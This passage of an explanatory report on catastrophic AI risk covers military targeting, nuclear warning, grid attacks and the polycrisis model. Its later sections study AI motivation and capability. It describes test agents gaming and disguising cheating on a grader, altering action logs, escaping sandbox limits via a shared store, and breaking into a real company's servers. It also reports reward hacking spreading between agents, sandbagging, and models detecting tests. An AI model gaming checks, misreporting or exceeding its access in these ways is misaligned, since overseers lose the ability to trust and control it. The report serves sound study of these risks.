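Accuracy figures are also scarce. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have closed.

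The clearest testimony about excessive trust in AI comes from Gaza. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had identified up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, even though they knew the system was wrong in around 10% of cases. At that rate, it would have misidentified up to about 3,700 people, though not all of them would have been attacked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently.

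None of these wars provides a fair comparison between similar strikes with and without AI. Armies could make that comparison possible by publishing which strikes used AI and how many civilians died in each. Until they do, neither their claim that AI protects civilians nor the claim that it makes each strike deadlier is proven. The evidence that AI increases the number of strikes is much stronger.

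### Systems that inform nuclear decisions

A mistake in a nuclear crisis could kill millions of people and cause famine elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI is still making nuclear war more likely, partly by encouraging arms races and miscalculation.

AI could lead a country to launch missiles through miscalculation. For example, satellites might detect what look like missile launches, and an AI system might tell the duty officers that an attack is almost certainly under way. The country's leader would have only minutes to decide, because the incoming missiles might destroy the country's own. With no time to examine the raw data, the officers would pass on the system's conclusion, and the leader might order a launch that no one could call back. The Global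 Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that commanders under such pressure might rely on an AI recommendation instead of waiting for detailed analysis.

Even a very accurate system could mislead them. Suppose it detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, then in a million days there would be about one real alarm and 100 false ones:

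chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) = about 1%

An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99% of days might be almost sure that an attack was coming, even though the alarm was almost certainly false.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had doubts about the system because it was new. An officer who had watched an AI system perform perfectly for ten years might doubt it less.

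AI used outside nuclear warning systems could also raise the risk of nuclear war. The American defence think tank CNAS (2025) lists the balance between nuclear arsenals and the use of AI in conventional weapons among the areas to examine. If AI helped one country find another's hidden submarines, for instance, the second country might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to use them early. AI-guided weapons might also hit sites connected with nuclear forces, which could provoke nuclear retaliation, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

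AI might also help prevent a nuclear war. Software that compared data from many sensors could expose a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time to think. The benefit depends largely on whether leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning or to respond faster. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

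### How a power cut becomes a disaster

Water systems, hospitals and telephones need electricity, so an attack on the grid harms people by disrupting all of them. The harm increases the longer the power is out.

| Time without power | What fails | Who is in most danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Lifts, traffic lights, air conditioning and medical devices at home | People who need oxygen machines, and older people in hot or cold weather |
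| Days | Water pumps, sewage pumps, phone masts and refrigerators | Dialysis patients, people who need refrigerated insulin, and babies |
| Weeks | Hospital generators, as fuel deliveries stop, and much of the food supply | Almost everyone, because dirty water spreads disease as clinics close |

In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number normally expected, and found that deaths rose by 28%, or about 90 people. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the additional deaths were from disease, so a count of accidents alone would have missed them.

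Power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees, and a software bug had silenced the alarms in a control room, so the operators did not realise how quickly the grid was failing. The case did not involve a cyberattack or AI, but it shows how an ordinary software fault can contribute to deaths hundreds of kilometres away.

New York had its power back by the following evening. A two-week blackout could kill many more than 14 times as many people as the one-day blackout did, because generators would run out of fuel and patients would miss several treatments in a row. But aid would also arrive, so multiplying the one-day toll by 14 would not give a reliable estimate.

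Hackers have also cut power. In December 2015 they opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and left about 225,000 customers without electricity. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within hours. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers in Britain's National Health Service. The service cancelled thousands of hospital appointments, though a later study found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) puts the cost of the attack at £92 million.

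Both attacks happened before today's AI systems existed. Depending on how good it is at hacking, AI could help less skilled attackers carry out similar attacks, or help skilled ones attack many places at once. To cause a humanitarian disaster, the disruption would have to outlast stores of fuel and clean water and cover an area too large for neighbouring regions to help. Attackers could prolong the disruption by destroying equipment that takes months to replace, or by striking again whenever engineers restored the supply. In wartime, shelling might also keep the engineers away. Humanitarian law gives special protection to hospitals and drinking-water systems, and the ICRC says this applies to cyberattacks too.

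Accidents could have similar effects. Bales points out that an AI system might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents, because one failure could bring down a whole network of systems.

### The polycrisis model

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, also asks what would happen if several kinds of harm from AI arrived together. His polycrisis model makes three claims:

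1. AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and a concentration of wealth and power.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, in the broad sense that covers a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

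Suppose a cyberattack contaminates a city's water, and 100 people would fall ill if most residents followed the advice to boil it. A false rumour that the water company is lying would normally make nobody ill. But if the rumour spreads during the attack and thousands of people ignore the advice, 1,000 might fall ill. In that case, 900 of the illnesses would occur only because the attack and the rumour happened together.

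Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has limitless ambitions. His model does not require a superintelligent system that wants to take over. He describes four ways AI could leave society less able to deal with its problems.

| How society becomes less able to cope | Evidence for the general pattern | What nobody has shown |
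|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state | Researchers have described this in past societies | That AI will increase unemployment and inequality enough to cause it |
| One emergency uses up the staff and money needed for others | Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks | That AI will cause emergencies on this scale |
| Rich people can protect themselves and have less reason to act | One historical account links this to the collapse of earlier societies | That wealth would protect them when everyone depends on the same systems |
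| Disinformation stops people from agreeing on what to do | AI can write text about as persuasive as a person's | That this changes what whole societies do |

The second pattern has the best support, because a nurse who is treating one patient cannot treat another. The last is weaker than it seems, since Bales himself says that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. All four patterns are plausible, but none of the evidence shows two harms from AI making each other worse. Researchers could test this by comparing cities that suffered both a cyberattack and a wave of disinformation with cities that suffered only one.

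The step from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe is even more speculative, as Bales acknowledges. He suggests three ways it could happen. A few people, companies or states might gain so much power that nobody could remove them. As in the Production Web, competition might push people to hand most important decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow goals, such as economic growth. Or society might be too divided to stop a hostile AI system from taking over.

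Bales deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. He leaves aside the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defences more than attacks, and mentions only briefly that a shocking accident might lead to better regulation, which would reduce other harms. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve more study.

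The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly concludes, after 18 months of meetings with experts, that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact. This conclusion is based on informed opinion rather than measurement.

Problems can also combine on a much smaller scale. In Minab, an outdated record, a weakened civilian-protection office and a very fast campaign all came before the same strike, although nobody has shown how much each contributed. A cyberattack on a city's water supply that would cause only a few days of inconvenience in peacetime could be deadly during a siege if shelling had already filled the hospitals.

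## Assessing motivation: would an AI system act harmfully?

For safety purposes, an AI system's motivation is a stable tendency to steer towards the same sort of result in different situations, even when something gets in its way. A system can have this tendency without malice or consciousness. A chess program, for example, has no wish to win, but it finds another attack when its opponent blocks one, and the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win.

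In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares using words like "seek" and "try" for AI systems to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. A system trained by trial and error acts as though it still wants the results that earned it rewards in training, which helps people predict what it will do.

Some researchers think such language misleads. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the "reasoning" a model writes before it acts is only text that is plausible given its training and instructions, so nobody should read intentions into it. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios in *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that it is extremely hard to describe what AI agents now do without human terms. The critics' caution matters most when the evidence is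 something a model wrote about itself, and less when researchers change one feature of a situation and count how often the model's actions change.

### Harm as an aim, a means or a side effect

An AI agent running a city's waterworks could hurt people for different reasons. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what the agent would do if its action turned out to hurt nobody.

| Role of the harm | Example | If nobody got hurt |
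|---|---|---|
| Aim | An attacker has instructed the agent to poison the city | The agent has failed, so it tries again |
| Means | The agent has to collect unpaid bills, so it cuts off a hospital's water | The hospital has no reason to pay, so the agent looks for other ways to put pressure on it |
| Side effect | The agent has to save money, so it uses less disinfectant | The agent still saves money and carries on |

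The first of RAND's requirements for human extinction is an aim to cause it, but an AI system could also cause very large-scale harm as a means to another goal or as a side effect. Competition between firms could cause such harm even if no AI system were itself harmful.

Harm is often easiest to prevent when it is a side effect, because the agent gains nothing from the harm itself. If the managers set a minimum dose of disinfectant, the agent can look for savings elsewhere. An agent that uses harm as a means to its goal has a reason to get around any safeguard against it.

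### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have reasons to do some of the same dangerous things.

1. A capable system chooses actions that make its goal more likely to succeed.
2. Money, computing power, information and access to other computers help with almost any goal.
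3. A system that people have switched off can no longer work towards its goal.
4. The system therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody asked it to do either.
5. If people might stop it, it also has a reason to deceive them or take away their power to interfere.

Researchers call acquiring resources and surviving "instrumental goals" because they are useful for reaching other goals. Bengio adds that models learn from text written by people, who care a great deal about staying alive and controlling their circumstances, so imitating people may strengthen a model's tendency to pursue these goals.

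A simple calculation shows why the argument covers so many goals. Imagine a system that can bring about only one outcome if it lets people switch it off, but *n* different outcomes if it keeps running. If its goal ranks all the outcomes in a random order, then:

chance that its favourite outcome requires staying on = n ÷ (n + 1)

With nine outcomes available to a running system, the chance is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result for a broad class of simplified decision problems.

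The obvious weakness is that developers don't choose goals at random. They train models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, and a system that valued stopping on request would rank that outcome first. Whether training achieves this depends on what it actually rewards. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In simplified form, training favours breaking the rule when:

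reward for cheating − (chance of getting caught × penalty) > reward for honest work

If an AI agent is trained on a task that nobody can complete honestly, honest work earns it nothing. Suppose cheating earns 10 points, and a monitor catches one cheat in five and deducts 30 points. Cheating then earns 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4 points on average, so training will encourage it. If the monitor caught half the cheats, the average would fall to −5. But Baum points out that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. The agent may then treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as guidance on what its developers want.

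Another objection is that most tasks are too small to make seeking power worthwhile. An agent that has to fix one fault in a program doesn't need vast wealth or armed force, and trying to get them would only slow it down. People also pursue most of their goals within ordinary limits, without seizing control of whatever might affect the outcome. This is a good reason to expect that most AI systems will do most of their work without trying to gain power. It is less reassuring when a small task turns out to be very hard, because the system may then be able to complete it only by dishonest means.

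The strongest objection is that having a reason to do something doesn't mean doing it. Every bookkeeper has a reason to steal, but most don't. Defenders of the argument reply that taking resources will become easier and less risky as AI improves. But that matters only if difficulty and risk were what held the system back, and not if its goals already rule out theft. The argument therefore identifies a pressure that developers have to overcome, but it can't show how often they will fail.

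The UN panel's examples of AI systems avoiding shutdown show that developers sometimes fail. A much larger failure became known in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The incident is the subject of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

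The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what an agent can affect. OpenAI had not given many of them internet access or a way to contact one another. But they could all install software from the same internal store, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Agents then used the store as a message board and, by the end of May, to reach the internet.

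OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May. The next problem came on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the store. The people who handled the crash did not realise what was going on. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board, and restarted its tests.

In the main test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. On 8 July an agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a new message board. Within about four hours, the agents found a way to get the answers without doing the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next, drawing on a joint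 investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

The agents could have handed in their answers at that point. But they had read a published description of the test and inferred that the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to disguise their cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the cheating would have passed anyway. The agents tried to manipulate the grader and alter the records of their actions. Some deliberately ended their runs, risking failure, so that the others could learn how the grader worked.

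The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts left exposed on the internet, and it shared them. Over the next few days, agents ran their own programs on dozens of the company's servers, copied private data and collected more passwords. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the week Greenblatt's team studied, and 700 of them joined the attack. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files.

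Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By 19 July, agents had also taken full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the company connected the two attacks. Mallen told Axios that earlier AI cheating had been like a student looking at an answer sheet, while this was more like a whole class plotting to break into the teacher's office.

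The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several login credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

### What the agents were after

The agents harmed Hugging Face as a means to other goals. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often joined the attack to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared equipment and passwords. Greenblatt does not list hurting the company among their reasons. OpenAI's software store crashed as a side effect of heavy use.

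The incident also supports the resource-seeking argument. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access, information and passwords because these might be useful to the group. They were only trying to pass a test, which weakens the objection that small tasks are safe. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

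The agents that ended their own runs also fit the argument, because survival is only a means to an agent's goal. An agent has no reason to keep running if stopping would serve its goal better. Replacing one agent at a time might therefore do little to stop a group that shares a goal.

Some agents recognised the problem. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but added that the goal was a solution. Another wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange as an example of how agents could push one another into behaviour that nobody intended.

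In another case, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry.

### The UN panel's three conditions

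The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that could together lead to loss of control:

- **A misaligned goal.** The agents were trying to get a passing score by any route, while OpenAI wanted an honest measure of their skills.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They could find and use security flaws that nobody had known about.
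- **An environment that allows it.** They shared a poorly protected software store, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and nobody stopped them for days.

Removing any one of the conditions would have prevented the break-in. But the conditions also affect one another. OpenAI had put the agents in an environment without internet access, but they were capable enough to change it.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. OpenAI eventually stopped these agents, but this does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

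Tucker and colleagues think the panel blamed the wrong thing. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They worry that talk of misaligned goals lets the company avoid blame.

This is fair as a criticism of OpenAI. The panel says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and Bengio, its co-chair, writes that his choice of words does not excuse developers. But the critics' explanation implies that similar agents in a similar set-up would break the rules again, which is what a propensity is. It is unclear how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the impossible tasks. Running the same test with solvable tasks, or with an acceptable way to give up, would help separate the two.

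### How researchers test propensity

In a typical propensity test, researchers give a model a task and an opportunity to break a rule, then repeat the scenario many times:

propensity = runs in which the model broke the rule ÷ runs in which it had the chance

A test of motivation needs a comparison. If a model deletes a file in 10% of runs when it was supposed to keep it, it may simply be careless. But carelessness is a poor explanation if the model deletes the file in 10% of runs when doing so raises its score and in none when it doesn't. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which likens research on AI "scheming" to earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, criticises the field for relying on anecdotes and calls for proper control conditions.

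*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a comparison to test whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects the grader to reward it. Both motives normally produce the same behavior, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

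Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
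|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed that it wouldn't be. It might therefore have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test. The difference also grew on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. In tests of harmless programming habits, such as which quotation marks to use, training increased the grader's influence but had little effect on how the model chose between users, leaders and the law. The trend was weaker and less certain in some of these tests. The results also provide little evidence about the version of o3 that OpenAI released publicly, which did have safety training.

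A model's tendencies can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct work that would fail or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to fool the test, which the instructions forbade.

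Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. A cheat also shows other agents how to do it, which would explain why many copied even a rejected one.

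Cheating could also spread from a single source. In each network of 256 agents, Vaid included one that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat, 30% were cheating. The figure was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

These tendencies varied with the context and the model. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so most of the effect seems to have come from the conversation itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the figures may not apply to other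 kinds of work. Still, they show that testing one agent alone can badly underestimate how often a team will cheat.

Newer models can also behave much better than older ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

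A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that gets many opportunities. If each one carried the same independent risk, then:

chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities = 1 − 0.969ⁿ

The chance would reach 50% after 22 opportunities and 96% after 100. Most real tasks do not offer such an easy way out of the sandbox, so these figures are not forecasts for everyday use. But because the chance grows with each opportunity, developers cannot rely on good behaviour alone, even from a model that rarely breaks the rules.

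### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes propensity tests less informative, because an AI system that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it otherwise would. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to how fast they drive elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

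To see how much this could matter, imagine a model that never breaks a rule when it suspects a test but does so half the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, researchers would measure:

(96% × 0%) + (4% × 50%) = 2%

Evaluators would record a violation rate of 2% for a model whose rate could be close to 50% in ordinary use. A real model may be nothing like this. It might consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one, and it might behave just as well either way, as a good waiter does whether or not one of the diners is a restaurant critic. But evaluators cannot tell from the test result alone whether a model would behave as well in ordinary use.

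The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2's improvement in the sandbox. The model may have become better behaved, better at detecting tests, or both. According to Help Net Security, its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 96% figure comes from a different test, so nobody can use it to correct the 3.1%.

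A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and had read about it. Their mistaken beliefs about the grader kept them going for days after they had found the answers. A model might also treat a real system as part of an exercise and do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

Researchers have a few ways around the problem. Højmark and colleagues used extra training to change what their models believed, because a model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a trap. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, since inconsistent data can reveal that a scenario is a test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring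 real work avoids the artificial setting of a test, but the AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening.

### Does cheating on a test mean a system would cause mass harm?

Cheating is common among today's strongest models. The AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. But this doesn't show that they would harm people, since plenty of people who cheat in exams would never hurt anyone.

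If researchers catch an AI system cheating on tests, that is strong evidence that developers cannot trust it to obey its instructions, but very weak evidence that it would be willing to kill. For example, a careful system might almost always follow the rules and cheat on 2% of hard tests. An unscrupulous one might cheat on 80% but stop before seriously hurting people, and a ruthless one might cheat on 90% and be willing to kill. The unscrupulous system is 40 times as likely to cheat as the careful one, but the ruthless system is only 1.125 times as likely to cheat as the unscrupulous one (90 ÷ 80), so cheating barely helps researchers distinguish between those two.

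The Hugging Face incident is somewhat stronger evidence, because the agents damaged a real company unrelated to their task. Some continued after writing that they might not have permission, so any restraint they had was weak. Still, breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, and nobody was injured. Greenblatt also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while trying to fool the grader. None of this shows what they would have done if the next step had put lives at risk.

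A more informative test would keep the reward the same and gradually increase the harm, from a broken rule to a financial loss to an injured person. If violations fell sharply as the harm grew, the system would have some restraint that ordinary cheating tests miss, but there would be much more reason for alarm if they stayed level. The most extreme scenarios are also the least believable, however, so the model would be most likely to suspect a test in the cases that matter most.

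*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the difficulty of ensuring that a system's motives are safe in situations where it could really succeed in acting against people's wishes. Developers cannot safely give a system control of a country's power stations to find out whether it would hand control back. They have to study its behaviour in safer situations and judge whether it would behave the same way with real control.

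## Assessing ability: could an AI system carry it out?

An AI agent willing to poison a city's water could do so only if it could get control of the water treatment plant. Researchers check for such abilities with capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when it is trying to succeed. A reliable finding that a system can't do something would be very valuable, because it would hold regardless of the system's goals or who was using it.

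In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that developers' tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour. Chin treats these abilities as hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, because the same knowledge of biology can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

### How a capability evaluation works

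Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI agent could take over a waterworks.

1. Testers choose a task that resembles the dangerous one. They build a copy of the plant's computer network with simulated pumps, so that nobody gets hurt.
2. They draw out the agent's best performance. They give it good tools, clear instructions, plenty of computing time and many attempts, and they use a version that doesn't refuse.
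3. They compare the result with a human baseline, such as how far a professional security tester gets in two days.
4. They set a threshold, which is the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards. They do this before they see the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

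A threshold usually describes a real-world ability, which no test measures directly. For example, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's rules, a model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Someone still has to decide which test scores count as "significant" help. Thresholds also need a safety margin because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns, governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it.

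### Why a score can be too low or too high

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) describes hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Giving a model ten times the computing budget improved its performance by up to 59%, and the person running it needed no extra skill.

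A system could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways to detect it. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Further training on a correct answer recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

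Tests can also be too easy. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Other scores are too high. Most test tasks have a clear goal and an automatic grader because that makes them quick to mark, but a real waterworks has old equipment, undocumented repairs and operators who might notice something odd. The model may also have cheated on the test or seen the answers during training.

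### Hacking and control of physical systems

Folkerts and colleagues tested models on two simulated networks. The first was a company's office network, which took 32 steps to break through. Those steps would take a human expert about 14 hours. The second was an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs pumps and valves, and attacking it took seven steps.

| Network | Average result | Best single run |
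|---|---|---|
| Company network (32 steps) | 1.7 steps for a model from August 2024, 9.8 for one from February 2026 | 22 steps |
| Industrial control system (7 steps) | 1.2 to 1.4 steps for the newest models | 3 steps |

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps on the company network in three of its ten attempts. The industrial result is the best reason to doubt that AI could attack a water plant by itself, but it comes from models that are now well out of date. Neither network had staff defending it, though a real one might.

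OpenAI's hacking test shows a similarly high level of skill. Before the Hugging Face attack, its models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) at least once. The attack is better evidence than the score, because the agents broke into a real company's servers. But they took over computers rather than machinery. To cause a long blackout, they would also have had to understand the equipment and stop engineers from restoring power by hand.

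Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. The agents that acted against real people in the AI Security Institute's tests could do so because testers had given them internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing.

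Real cases of misuse provide another check on the scores. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Only one involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The cases show that people try to misuse AI, but they provide little evidence of how much harm the strongest models could do if misused.

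### Help with biological work

Uplift is how much AI help improves a person's performance. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but only one group can use AI in addition to the internet.

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, volunteers wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those without it. Someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon, because biological work depends on practical skill.

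*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill in a real laboratory by giving 153 beginners a series of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five in the group without AI (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped modestly, more than doubled the success rate or not helped at all.

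The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show the most that today's models could add. AISI has found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology goes well beyond that of people with PhDs, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Agents with search and programming tools are also becoming more useful for parts of biological design. But these findings are about knowledge and computer work, and the laboratory trial suggests that neither automatically makes a beginner good at experiments.

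Developers have acted before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Mythos Preview has probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched a later model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. This also blocked questions from researchers who had good reasons to ask them.

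Such decisions can rest on evidence from few experts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that the tests that relied on human judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials and specialists responded to an imaginary pandemic from an AI-designed virus. The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Knowing how much AI multiplies the chance of success isn't enough to decide between these views, because the danger also depends on how likely success was without AI. Doubling a beginner's one-in-a-million chance leaves it tiny, but doubling a well-equipped team's chance from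 20% to 40% would be extremely serious. Most published trials test beginners rather than well-equipped teams.

### Persuasion and concealment

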